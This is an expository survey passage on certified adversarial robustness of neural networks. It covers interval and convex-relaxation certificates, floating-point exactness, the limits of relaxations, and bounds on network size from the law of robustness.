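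Any such function can approximate a step. If $t$ is rescaled so that its limits are 0 and 1, then for large $\mu$, $t(\mu x)$ is close to 0 when $x$ is clearly negative and close to 1 when $x$ is clearly positive. Wang and colleagues subtract a step at the right end of an interval from a step at the left end, which gives a function close to 1 on the interval and close to 0 some distance outside it.

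For a rectangle in $m$ dimensions, the construction adds the $m$ differences. The sum is close to $m$ inside the rectangle and at most about $m-1$ clearly outside it, so one more step function can distinguish the two cases. This sum replaces the ReLU formula for the minimum, whose interval bounds took up much of the original proof.

The rest of the construction is the same except for the thickness of the slices. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a slice that should return exactly 1 returns slightly less. Wang and colleagues leave room for these errors by making the slices $\delta/3$ thick instead of $\delta/2$. They call the theorem's two-sided property "interval approximation".

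### From a robust classifier to a certifiable one

Wang and colleagues use the theorem to show that robust classifiers have certifiable counterparts. Let $f$ be a continuous score that assigns an input $x$ to one class if $f(x)<\frac12$ and to the other if $f(x)\ge\frac12$. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that need certificates. Suppose $f$ is robust at $\ell_\infty$ radius $r$ at every input in $S$ and never equals $\frac12$ on the boxes of radius $r$ around these inputs. Then, for any squashable activation, some network makes the same predictions as $f$ on $S$, and interval analysis certifies all of these predictions at radius $r$.

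Let $\delta'$ be the smallest distance between $f$ and $\frac12$ on any of the boxes, and choose a network that interval-approximates $f$ with tolerance $\delta<\delta'$. If $f$ stays below $\frac12$ on a box, its maximum there is at most $\frac12-\delta'$. The network's upper interval bound is then at most $\frac12-\delta'+\delta$, which is below $\frac12$. The same argument applies to the other class, using the lower bound.

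The proof requires $\delta'$ to be positive. If $S$ is finite, this follows from the other assumptions, because a continuous function attains its minimum on finitely many closed boxes. If $S$ is infinite, $f$ may come arbitrarily close to $\frac12$ without reaching it, and then no single tolerance is small enough. The condition therefore adds no assumption for a list of test images, but a result covering all the images a classifier might receive must also assume that the margin stays above some positive number.

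With more than two classes, approximating the scores directly may not be enough. Suppose that on some box the right score is always exactly 1 higher than its rival, while both rise and fall by 5 across the box. The classifier is robust there, but the separate ranges of the two scores overlap, so even perfect interval bounds prove nothing. The remedy is to give the network different scores,

$$G_i(x)=F_i(x)-\max_{j\ne i}F_j(x).$$

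The functions $G_i$ are also continuous. If class $y$ leads by at least $\delta'$ everywhere on the box, then $G_y\ge\delta'$ and all the other $G_i$ are at most $-\delta'$. Interval approximation with any tolerance below $\delta'$ therefore keeps the output interval for $G_y$ above the intervals for the other $G_i$.

This applies to a classifier built from the cone functions of Huster and colleagues. It has one function for each class, positive on that class's images and negative on the others, and is built using only the 95% of CIFAR-10 images that lie at least $c=0.392$ from every image of another class. Within $\ell_\infty$ distance $r$ of one of these images, the score of its class is at least $1-2r/c$ and every other score is at most $-(1-2r/c)$. At radius 8/255, these bounds are 0.84 and $-0.84$. A ReLU network that interval-approximates the ten scores with a tolerance below 0.84 therefore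 classifies all these images correctly and has an interval certificate for each.

So if an interval-trained network certifies far fewer of its training images at this radius, the interval method itself is not the cause. For new images, the corollary assumes that an accurate and robust classifier exists.

### Rounded arithmetic

All these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of every operation. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, $1+2^{-24}$ rounds to 1, so Baader and colleagues' formula for the minimum fails to return the smaller of $1$ and $2^{-24}$. Rounding can also invalidate certificates. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, cite work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showing that a network with a valid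 proof of robustness in real arithmetic can still be open to attack when a computer runs it.

The proofs over the real numbers also use very large weights, which may exceed the largest number a format can store. Hwang and colleagues therefore had to build their networks differently, but the theorem they obtained is stronger. Let $f$ be any function from $\mathbb R^d$ to $\mathbb R$, and let $\hat f$ be the function that rounds its values to the nearest floating-point number. Then there is a network $\nu$ that uses only floating-point operations and satisfies

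$$\nu^\sharp(B)=\big[\min\hat f(B),\;\max\hat f(B)\big]$$

for every box $B$ of floating-point inputs in $[-1,1]^d$. The tolerance $\delta$ has disappeared, and $f$ no longer has to be continuous.

Both changes arise because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers. The network has to match finitely many inputs and boxes, whereas over the real numbers there are infinitely many, and Hwang and colleagues cite proofs that exact bounds are then impossible even for some simple functions. Because there is no floating-point number between one and the next, a bump can also jump from 1 at one number to 0 at the next, without passing through the intermediate values it would have to take over the real numbers.

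The construction still slices the target by height, but now uses one slice for every representable value. For each value $z$, a network computes exactly whether $\hat f(x)\ge z$, and a weighted sum of these networks gives the output. Rounding also affects this sum, so Hwang and colleagues choose weights for which every partial sum rounds to the right number. The construction is even less practical than the original, because single precision has about 2.1 billion numbers between $-1$ and $1$, and an image has thousands of coordinates.

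The theorem covers the standard 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats. It holds for ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and four other common activations, provided that the software returns correctly rounded values. It also holds for the identity activation $\sigma(x)=x$, even though a network with this activation can compute only affine functions over the real numbers.

The exception is possible because floating-point addition is not affine. In single precision, consecutive numbers between $2^{23}=8{,}388{,}608$ and $2^{24}$ are exactly 1 apart. Take an $x$ between 0 and 1, add 8,388,608 and then subtract it again. If $x=0.3$, the sum rounds to 8,388,608 and the result is 0. If $x=0.7$, it rounds to 8,388,609 and the result is 1. Two additions thus compute

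$$(x\oplus 2^{23})\ominus 2^{23}=\begin{cases}0 & 0\le x\le\tfrac12\\ 1 & \tfrac12<x\le1,\end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ and $\ominus$ are addition and subtraction with rounding. Interval analysis bounds this step function exactly. It returns $[0,0]$ for the box $[0,0.5]$, $[1,1]$ for $[0.6,1]$ and $[0,1]$ for $[0,1]$. Step functions are what the construction needs, and here rounding supplies them without any nonlinear activation.

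Rounding can also reduce expressive power. Suppose an activation has different limits at $-\infty$ and $+\infty$ but is constant over every number that a floating-point format can store. It is squashable, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues applies to it in real arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the network cannot reach the inputs where the activation changes, so no universal approximation theorem can hold.

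The corollary for robust classifiers also becomes simpler, since it requires neither continuity nor a margin. If a classifier on floating-point inputs is robust on a set of inputs, some network makes the same predictions on that set, and interval analysis can prove that network robust there. Hwang and colleagues replace the classifier's scores with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. These scores are constant on the box around each input in the set, and the theorem shows that a network can reproduce them exactly.

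A network with the identity activation performs only additions and multiplications, in a fixed order, so the theorem also has a consequence for ordinary programs. Hwang and colleagues consider programs that always terminate, accept finite floating-point numbers and return finite or infinite ones. They prove that any such program, even one with loops and if-statements, can be replaced by one that uses only floating-point additions, multiplications and constants and gives the same output for every input. The replacement's interval bounds are also exact. The step function above, for example, does the job of the instruction "if $x$ is greater than one half, return 1, otherwise return 0". Infinite inputs are excluded because adding to infinity or multiplying it never gives a finite number.

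These certificates apply to one exact sequence of rounded operations. Interval software normally rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the interval also contains the exact result. Hwang and colleagues round the bounds the same way the network rounds its values, because they want to bound the rounded computation itself. Their definition of a network also fixes the order in which each neuron adds its inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, a different order can give a different sum. Similarly, a compiler that simplifies $(x+2^{23})-2^{23}$ to $x$ removes the step function.

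## What intervals and other convex relaxations cannot certify exactly

The interval approximation theorem leaves a gap of up to $\delta$ between the bounds and the true range. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) showed that this gap cannot always be reduced to zero, even for a dataset of only three points. They conclude that interval-certifiable networks cannot classify non-trivial datasets, and that this explains the accuracy gap seen in practice. Their theorem is correct, but it supports a much narrower conclusion.

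### Three points on a line

A network classifies the inputs $-2$, $0$ and $2$, labelled $-1$, $+1$ and $-1$, by the sign of its single output. Neighbouring inputs are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at all three for every radius below 1. The function $1-|x|$ achieves this. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network has interval certificates at all three inputs for every radius below 1.

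Suppose that a network $f$ had all these certificates. Then $f$ would be positive between $-1$ and $1$ and negative just outside, so by continuity $f(-1)=f(1)=0$. The certificates cover only radii below 1, so they never include the inputs $-1$ and $1$, and these zeros don't contradict them. To reach a contradiction, we need a box $[-r,r]$, with $r<1$, on which the interval bounds contain 0.

Run the network on $-1$ and on $1$, and note the two values of each neuron. Now pick a number $z$ strictly between a neuron's two values, or equal to both if they coincide. The claim is that the neuron's interval bounds contain $z$ on some box $[-r,r]$ with $r<1$. For the input itself this is obvious, and the rest follows layer by layer:

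1. If a neuron computes a weighted sum, $z$ divides the segment between its two values in some ratio (if they coincide, take the midpoint). Choose the number that divides each incoming neuron's two values in the same ratio. The weighted sum of these numbers is $z$. On a large enough box the incoming bounds contain all of them, and since interval analysis treats the neurons as independent, it has to allow for this combination.
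2. If a ReLU has two different outputs, any $z$ strictly between them is positive, and it also lies strictly between the ReLU's two inputs. The ReLU passes it on unchanged.
3. If a ReLU has the same output twice, either its two inputs coincide or neither is positive. In the second case it maps everything between them to 0.

The network's output is 0 at both $-1$ and $1$, so its interval bounds contain 0 on some box $[-r,r]$ with $r<1$, and the certificate at that radius fails. Mirman and colleagues use a similar induction to prove a version for any number of inputs. Their result covers every arrangement of affine and ReLU layers, including convolutional and residual networks.

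The network $1-R(x)-R(-x)$ shows how interval analysis loses precision. Its two neurons have the values $(0,1)$ at $x=-1$ and $(1,0)$ at $x=1$, and the output is 0 at both points. The midpoint of these pairs, $(\frac12,\frac12)$, would also give the output 0, but no input produces it. Interval analysis cannot exclude this pair on the box $[-\frac12,\frac12]$, because both neurons have the bounds $[0,\frac12]$ there. The certificates at $x=0$ therefore stop at radius $\frac12$, although the network is robust up to radius 1.

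### Every radius, or every fixed radius

This result is compatible with the theorem of Baader and colleagues that interval-certifiable networks approximate every continuous function, because the two results order their quantifiers differently. Mirman and colleagues show that every network fails at some radius below 1. The approximation theorem implies, as is easy to check, that for any given radius below 1 some network succeeds.

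For a radius $r<1$, the function $1-|x|$ is at least $1-r$ on the box $[-r,r]$ and at most $-(1-r)$ on the boxes of radius $r$ around $-2$ and $2$. A network that interval-approximates it with a tolerance below $1-r$ therefore has certificates at all three points, for radius $r$ and every smaller one. The tolerance must approach zero as $r$ approaches 1, which is why no single network has these certificates for every radius below 1.

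The sliced network for $|x|$ from the previous section is an example. Suppose it has $N$ slices of height $1/N$ up to height 1, and more slices above that up to height 3. On $[-r,r]$ only the slice that contains $r$ has loose bounds, and the upper bound on $|x|$ first reaches 1 at $r=1-\frac{1}{2N}$. Subtracting the network from 1 gives a classifier that interval analysis certifies at $x=0$ for every radius below $1-\frac{1}{2N}$, and at $-2$ and $2$ for every radius below 1. The limit at $x=0$ is 0.9 with five slices and 0.99 with fifty. As the theorem predicts, there is always a radius at which certification fails, but more slices bring it as close to 1 as desired.

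The same holds for any finite dataset with two labels, by Wang and colleagues' corollary for robust classifiers. For every fixed radius below half the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between points with different labels, some network can be certified robust at every point in the dataset.

The theorem thus shows that certificates cannot cover all radii up to the half-distance, but it does not rule out approximate certification. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the usual radius of 8/255 is at most about a sixth of the half-distance, so this theorem cannot explain the low certified accuracy at that radius.

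The journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), states the main result as "non-invertible functions can not be built such that interval analysis is precise everywhere". Taken literally, even this is too broad. The ReLU is not invertible, since it maps all negative numbers to 0, but interval analysis bounds it exactly. Interval analysis loses precision when a function moves away from a value and later returns to it, as $1-|x|$ does with 0.

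These limits also depend on the activation. Mirman and colleagues say that their theorems extend to any bounded monotone activation, but not to the absolute value, with which a single neuron can compute $1-|x|$ with exact interval bounds. MaxMin also avoids this limit. On $[-r,r]$ it receives $x$ and $-x$, both with the bounds $[-r,r]$, so the larger of the two is at most $r$. The lower bound on $1-\max(x,-x)$ is then $1-r$, which is positive for every $r<1$. In preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues, however, replacing the ReLU with non-monotone activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

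Lipschitz certificates don't have this problem either. The MaxMin network for $1-|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz by construction and outputs 1 at $x=0$, so its certificate covers every radius below 1. According to appliedAI's *Boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets*, a shallow $\ell_\infty$-distance network with one neuron per example can reach 100% robust accuracy on suitably separated data.

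### One hidden layer

A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues does rule out approximate certification, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The inputs are $2,4,6,\dots$ with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly $-1$ or $+1$ at each. For any radius $r$ between 0 and 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer has interval certificates at radius $r$ on $\lceil 2/r\rceil+5$ or more such points. Certification is therefore impossible for nine or more points at $r=\frac12$, and for 25 or more at $r=0.1$.

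This is because the output moves from $-1$ to $1$ or back between neighbouring points, which are 2 apart, so somewhere between them its slope is at least 1 in size. The sign of that slope alternates from one gap to the next, so each turn changes the slope by at least 2. With $k$ points, the kinks between the second point and the second-last one must change the slope by a total of at least $2(k-4)$.

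Every kink comes from a neuron that is zero on one side of it and has a nonzero slope everywhere on the other. So at one of the two end points, the absolute values of the active neurons' slopes add up to at least $k-4$. Most of these slopes cancel in the function itself, but interval analysis adds their absolute values, so the bounds at that end point extend from the correct output of $\pm1$ towards the wrong sign by at least $r(k-4)$. The certificate fails once $r(k-4)$ reaches 1, and for nine points at $r=\frac12$ it is 2.5. This argument is slightly sharper than the theorem, since it already excludes six points at this radius.

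One hidden layer is enough for classical universal approximation, and also for robustness on a line if no certificate is required. Mirman and colleagues show that for any finite set of labelled points on a line, a network with one hidden layer is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance between them. The network adds a triangular bump of height $1$ or $-1$ at each point. Two hidden layers are enough to certify robustness as well, because, as Mirman and colleagues note, the interval approximation theorem of Wang and colleagues needs at most two.

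The condition that the outputs be exactly $\pm1$ is easy to overlook, but the theorem depends on it. Classification needs only the right sign, and then one hidden layer is enough for this dataset. Take

$$f(x)=-1+2R(x-2.5)-8R(x-4.5)+24R(x-6.5).$$

On the boxes of radius $\frac12$ around $2$, $4$, $6$ and $8$, interval analysis returns

$$[-1,-1],\qquad[1,3],\qquad[-11,-1],\qquad[1,35],$$

so it certifies all four points. Each new neuron is zero on all the earlier boxes and large enough on the next one to outweigh everything before it. The pattern continues for any number of points and works at any radius below 1. The price is that the weights grow exponentially, roughly tripling with every point at this radius. So the theorem shows that one hidden layer cannot interval-approximate a bounded zigzag with many turns. It does not show, as the abstract suggests, that such networks cannot have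 certificates for the classification itself.

### Tighter relaxations for functions of one input

The three-point result leaves open whether tighter relaxations share the limitation. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) compared the commonly used relaxations in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call a network's analysis precise if the bounds equal the true output range on every box, and they ask which continuous piecewise linear functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network with a precise analysis.

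The relaxations differ in how they enclose a ReLU $y=R(v)$ whose input $v$ ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$:

- Interval bound propagation keeps only $0\le y\le u$ and forgets how $y$ depends on $v$.
- DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to a method called CROWN, uses one line below the graph and one above it: $\lambda v\le y\le \frac{u}{u-l}(v-l)$. Practical versions choose the slope $\lambda$ for each neuron. Baader, Müller and colleagues study two fixed versions, DeepPoly-0 with $\lambda=0$ and DeepPoly-1 with $\lambda=1$.
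- The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines at once, $y\ge0$ and $y\ge v$, with the same upper line. This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU, so no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can be tighter. The number of constraints can grow exponentially with depth.
- Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several neurons of a layer together, so they can also use the relations between those neurons.

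All of these except interval analysis handle affine layers exactly. In the results below for functions of one input, "Yes" means that every function of that kind has a network with a precise analysis.

| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | All piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly-0 | yes | yes | open |
| DeepPoly-1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
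| Multi-neuron, whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

The first row is complete for intervals, because on one input precise interval analysis is possible for monotone piecewise linear functions and no others. Such a function is a sum of steps that all rise, or all fall, from left to right. Two nested ReLUs compute each step with exact bounds, and these bounds add up without loss, like the ranges of the slices in the interval construction. Any continuous function that is not monotone leaves some value and returns to it, and Mirman and colleagues' argument shows that interval analysis of such a function cannot be precise.

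DeepPoly-0 computes the exact range of the absolute value, written as the network $R(x)+R(-x)$, on $[-1,1]$. Both neurons have the lower bound 0, and their upper bounds are the lines $\frac{1+x}{2}$ and $\frac{1-x}{2}$. These lines sum to 1, so the output bounds are $[0,1]$, whereas interval analysis gives $[0,2]$. The $x$ terms cancel because DeepPoly keeps both upper bounds as functions of the same $x$. It therefore also certifies $1-R(x)-R(-x)$ on the three-point dataset at every radius below 1.

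The precision of DeepPoly-0 still depends on how the function is written. The network $-x+2R(x)$ also computes $|x|$, but here DeepPoly-0 bounds the ReLU below by 0 and therefore the output by $-x$, which goes down to $-1$. The triangle relaxation uses both $R(x)\ge 0$ and $R(x)\ge x$, which together give $-x+2R(x)\ge|x|\ge 0$, so it is precise for both networks.

This difference grows exponentially with the number of kinks. A convex function with $n$ linear pieces has $n-1$ kinks, and a network with one hidden layer can produce each kink with a ReLU that faces left or right, as long as it adjusts the linear term to compensate, so $2^{n-1}$ networks represent the same function. The triangle relaxation is precise for all of them, because for convex functions of one input the lower and upper boundaries of the relaxation add up. DeepPoly-0 is precise for only one, in which every ReLU faces away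 from the function's minimum and no separate linear term remains. If the minimum is a single point and not a flat piece, this network needs two ReLUs there. With ten kinks, the triangle relaxation is precise for 1,024 networks and DeepPoly-0 for one. DeepPoly-1 can represent the same functions as DeepPoly-0, because replacing every $R(x)$ with $x+R(-x)$ exchanges the two lower bounds.

Baader, Müller and colleagues suspect that training with a tighter relaxation could find better networks, because it gives precise bounds for more of the candidate networks. Their theorems cannot settle this. Jovanović, Balunovic and colleagues also found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) that tighter relaxations lead to harder optimisation problems.

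None of the negative entries in the table excludes approximate certification, which the interval approximation theorem guarantees for all these relaxations.

### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, precise analysis fails for a much simpler function. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation is not precise for any finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$. The maximum is convex and never decreases when either input rises, so no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can be precise for all functions with these two properties.

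The obvious network is $x_2+R(x_1-x_2)$. On the square $[0,1]^2$ the ReLU's input ranges over $[-1,1]$, so the triangle relaxation gives

$$x_2+R(x_1-x_2)\;\le\; x_2+\frac{(x_1-x_2)+1}{2}=\frac{x_1+x_2+1}{2}.$$

At $(1,1)$ the right-hand side is $\frac32$, while the maximum never exceeds 1. The ReLU's input is 0 there, but the upper line allows an output of $\frac12$. The relaxation uses the range of $x_1-x_2$, but not the fact that this difference can be large only when $x_2$ is small.

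To show that no other network does better, Baader, Müller and colleagues consider a small neighbourhood of a point on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear, so they can choose the point and neighbourhood such that every neuron either never switches there or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside this neighbourhood, all the switching neurons depend only on $x_1-x_2$. They merge these neurons layer by layer until one ReLU remains, and show that merging never loosens the triangle bounds. The remaining network has the form $b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\alpha R(x_1-x_2)$. To compute the maximum, it must be $x_2+R(x_1-x_2)$, whose bounds are not precise. The original network's bounds are at least as loose, so they are not precise either.

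The box on which a network's bounds are inexact may be tiny. On a square with side $s$, the triangle bound for the obvious network is too high by $s/2$, and a network with more regions can restrict the unavoidable error to smaller squares. As with the three points, the theorem rules out a network whose bounds are exact on every box, but it allows bounds within any fixed tolerance.

The failure also has little to do with how hard the function is to bound. The maximum rises with both inputs, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range, as Baader, Müller and colleagues point out. Interval analysis does this if the network has MaxMin as a built-in operation.

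### The universal convex barrier

Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), the relaxation encloses the ReLU's output $c=R(x_1-x_2)$ jointly with $x_2$. On $[0,1]^2$, every actual pair satisfies $c+x_2\le1$. This constraint is linear, so it also holds on the smallest convex set containing these pairs, and the upper bound on the output $c+x_2$ is exactly 1. The same reasoning works on every other box because the output is linear in the jointly enclosed quantities. The bound improves only if the group includes $x_2$, which never switches. An older multi-neuron method, $k$-ReLU, groups only neurons that can switch. Only one neuron can switch here, so $k$-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives an upper bound of $\frac32$.

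Mao and colleagues prove that no group size is large enough to give exact bounds for every network. They consider the tightest possible relaxation that works one layer at a time, which encloses all the neurons of a layer in the smallest convex set. For every input region and every $T>0$, there is a ReLU network whose true minimum lies at least $T$ above the lower bound from this relaxation.

Their construction is small enough to follow by hand. For inputs in $[-1,1]$, the first layer computes

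$$(u_1,u_2)=\big(R(x+1),\,R(x)\big).$$

As $x$ goes from $-1$ to $1$, this point moves from $(0,0)$ along a straight line to $(1,0)$, and from there along another to $(2,1)$. The rest of the network computes

$$2T\,|u_1-1|+2T\,\big|u_2-\tfrac12\big|.$$

On the bent path, the expression is at least $T$. But any convex set that contains the path also contains the midpoint of its two ends, $(1,\frac12)$, where the expression is 0. A layerwise relaxation passes the convex set on to the next layer, and later layers cannot remove the false point. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0.

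Enclosing several layers together does not solve this in general. A relaxation that encloses all $L$ layers at once is exact, but it has to solve the whole problem in one step. Mao and colleagues show that enclosing any fixed smaller share of the layers, even 99%, is not enough. One can insert identity layers between the two halves of the network until no group of jointly enclosed layers reaches from one half to the other. The error can again be arbitrarily large, even relative to the true range, and the result extends to sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier because it is not specific to methods that treat neurons one at a time.

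For the network at hand, the barrier excludes even approximate certification, because the error has no upper limit. But it concerns particular networks and says nothing against the functions they compute. The function in the example is also

$$T+2T\,R(-x)+4T\,R\big(x-\tfrac12\big)$$

on $[-1,1]$. Here both ReLU terms are at least 0, so plain interval analysis finds the exact minimum $T$. The coarsest relaxation succeeds on this network, while the tightest layerwise relaxation fails on the other.

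### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues generalise this remedy. Let $m$ and $M$ be the true minimum and maximum of a network's output $y$ on a given region. Append the layers

$$m+R(y-m)-R(y-M).$$

The two added ReLUs leave every value between $m$ and $M$ unchanged, so the network still computes the same function on the region. For any $y$, even one that the network never produces, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and $M-m$. A relaxation that encloses both ReLUs together includes this constraint and returns exactly $[m,M]$. So every continuous piecewise linear function has a network that the tightest layerwise relaxation bounds exactly on a given region. Using this construction to certify networks is circular, because building the extra layers requires knowing $m$ and $M$, and Mao and colleagues say it is not practical.

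They present it as a capability that relaxations of single neurons lack, and cite the impossibility result for the maximum. But the two results use different standards. The rewritten network needs exact bounds on one region chosen in advance, whereas the impossibility result requires exact bounds on every box. By the weaker standard, interval analysis is already enough if the two ReLUs are nested instead of side by side:

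$$m+R\big((M-m)-R(M-y)\big).$$

This too leaves values between $m$ and $M$ unchanged. The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one's input is at most $M-m$, and interval analysis keeps the result within $[m,M]$ however loose the bounds on $y$. For the maximum on $[0,1]^2$, interval analysis bounds $x_2+R(x_1-x_2)$ by $[0,2]$, and the nested layers with $m=0$ and $M=1$ reduce this to the exact range $[0,1]$. On the smaller square $[0,\frac12]^2$, interval analysis of the same network gives $[0,1]$, twice as wide as the exact range $[0,\frac12]$, so the network is not precise in the sense of Baader, Müller and colleagues.

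The comparison fails, but nothing here casts doubt on the theorem. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Multi-neuron relaxations do have an advantage for the maximum of two numbers, where they are precise on every box and the triangle relaxation cannot be. The rewriting theorem does not settle whether every piecewise linear function of several inputs has a network that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly on every box.

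### Splitting the input region

The other way to overcome this barrier is to divide the input region and keep the network unchanged. In the bent-path example, if $[-1,1]$ is split at 0, the first layer's outputs on each half form a single straight segment. The smallest convex set around them therefore contains only actual outputs, and the lower bound on each half is $T$. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact on any part of the input region that remains a convex polytope after every layer. Because a ReLU network has only finitely many linear regions, finitely many parts are always enough for exactness.

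Branch-and-bound, the basis of the leading complete verifiers, works in a similar way. It picks a neuron whose input can be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and repeats this until the bounds on every part are good enough. Mao and colleagues compare how many parts such a method needs in the worst case to guarantee the exact output range. The tightest layerwise relaxation never requires more parts than a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes requires far fewer. For the maximum of $d$ numbers, computed by comparing them one after another, a method based on DeepPoly has to examine $2^{d-1}$ parts (512 for ten numbers), while the multi-neuron relaxation needs no splits.

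Each part takes longer to analyse with a multi-neuron relaxation, but in this example the total time grows polynomially with $d$, compared with exponentially for DeepPoly. The comparison also assumes that the verifier must compute the exact range. To certify a prediction, it only has to show that the correct class scores highest, so it can stop splitting a part once the bounds have the right sign, even if they are loose.

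## How large certifiable networks must be and how hard they are to construct

A certifiable network may exist for a task and still be far too large to build. Part of its size is needed for robustness itself, whether or not the network can be certified. Keeping each layer 1-Lipschitz or keeping interval bounds tight may increase the size further. Most known lower bounds on size are for robustness alone. For certifiable networks, the known bounds are mainly upper bounds, each derived from one particular construction.

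### Fitting the training set robustly

A finite training set is the easier case. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) consider $N$ examples with $d$ coordinates each, from two classes at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. They prove that a ReLU network with about $Nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify all the examples correctly under every perturbation of a fixed size below $\varepsilon/2$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which have 3,072 values each, $Nd$ is about 154 million, an ordinary size for a network. They also show that networks able to handle every such dataset need at least about $\sqrt{Nd}$ parameters, which is only about 12,400 here, but leave open whether so few can be enough.

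A Lipschitz certificate asks for more, because the network must also be smooth between the examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show what this costs. They consider any class of functions with $p$ parameters, provided that the parameters are not astronomically large and that small changes to them change the function only a little. The labels must contain some noise, with average variance $\sigma^2>0$. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every $L$-Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most of them:

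$$\mathbb P\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

With $c=L=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, such a function differs from its mean by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million. The uniform distribution on a sphere has this property for some constant $c$, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Under these assumptions, with high probability, every function in the class with a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2-\eta$ satisfies

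$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A fit below the noise level with a constant Lipschitz bound therefore requires about $Nd$ parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose an $L$-Lipschitz function is fixed before the data are drawn, and the labels are random signs. By isoperimetry, either the set of inputs where the function is close to $1$ or the set where it is close to $-1$ has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the function fits all $N$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$. After rounding, $p$ parameters describe roughly $e^p$ different functions. The chance that any of them fits is then at most $e^{p-Nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $Nd/p$.

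The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so one can place a smooth bump of the right sign on each. Storing the positions and labels takes $N(d+1)$ parameters, and the sum of the bumps has a constant Lipschitz bound. With a smaller parameter count $p$, one can first project the points onto $p/N$ dimensions. This brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper by exactly the factor in the theorem.

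For CIFAR-10, ignoring the constants and the factor $\eta/\sigma$, a network with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55, one with 1.5 million about 10, and one with 154 million about 1. LipNeXt, with 256 million parameters, is above the 154 million threshold.

Bubeck and Sellke make a similar comparison for MNIST, which they call highly speculative. They replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because images fill only a small part of pixel space. With 60,000 images, a network then needs between one and ten million parameters under the law. In adversarial training experiments that they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. The classical rule of one parameter per equation would give tens of thousands of parameters.

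For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they predict that good robust models need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. This prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. They assume a value of around 2,000, but also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. They give a reason to distrust the estimate of 40, since data confined to a small region behaves, for the purposes of isoperimetry, as if it had more dimensions.

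The law also depends on label noise, because without it a small class might happen to contain a smooth function that fits perfectly, and no lower bound could hold. The law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. If the inputs don't satisfy isoperimetry, the law may be much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that about $N$ parameters may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives another lower bound for these distributions, $N^{1/d}$, which does not depend on the number of parameters. This bound arises because the more points a bounded region contains, the closer some points with different labels must be. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions it is about 1.004 and so hardly matters, but in ten dimensions it is about 3.

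Later work has brought the law closer to classification. *Does Order Matter* credits Das and colleagues with extending it from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it further to functions with several outputs, more varied mixtures of inputs, and samples that depend on one another.

The law applies directly to Lipschitz certificates, since a large $L$ shrinks them. It is less informative about interval certificates, because an interval-certifiable network may be extremely steep between the boxes being certified.

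### Robustness on new inputs

The known bounds on network size are far larger when the network must be robust on inputs outside the training set. Suppose all possible inputs of the two classes form sets $A$ and $B$ in $[0,1]^d$ that are $2\varepsilon$ apart. The distance scores from earlier then give a smooth classifier that is robust at every radius below $\varepsilon$. Yang et al. (2020) concluded from a similar result, and from the wide separation between classes in real datasets, that robustness is not inherently hard and that networks lack it because of how they are trained. Li and colleagues object that a smooth function can still be too complicated for a network of reasonable size. They prove that about $((1-c)\varepsilon)^{-d}$ parameters are enough for radius $c\varepsilon$, where $0<c<1$, and that in the worst case the number must grow exponentially with $d$.

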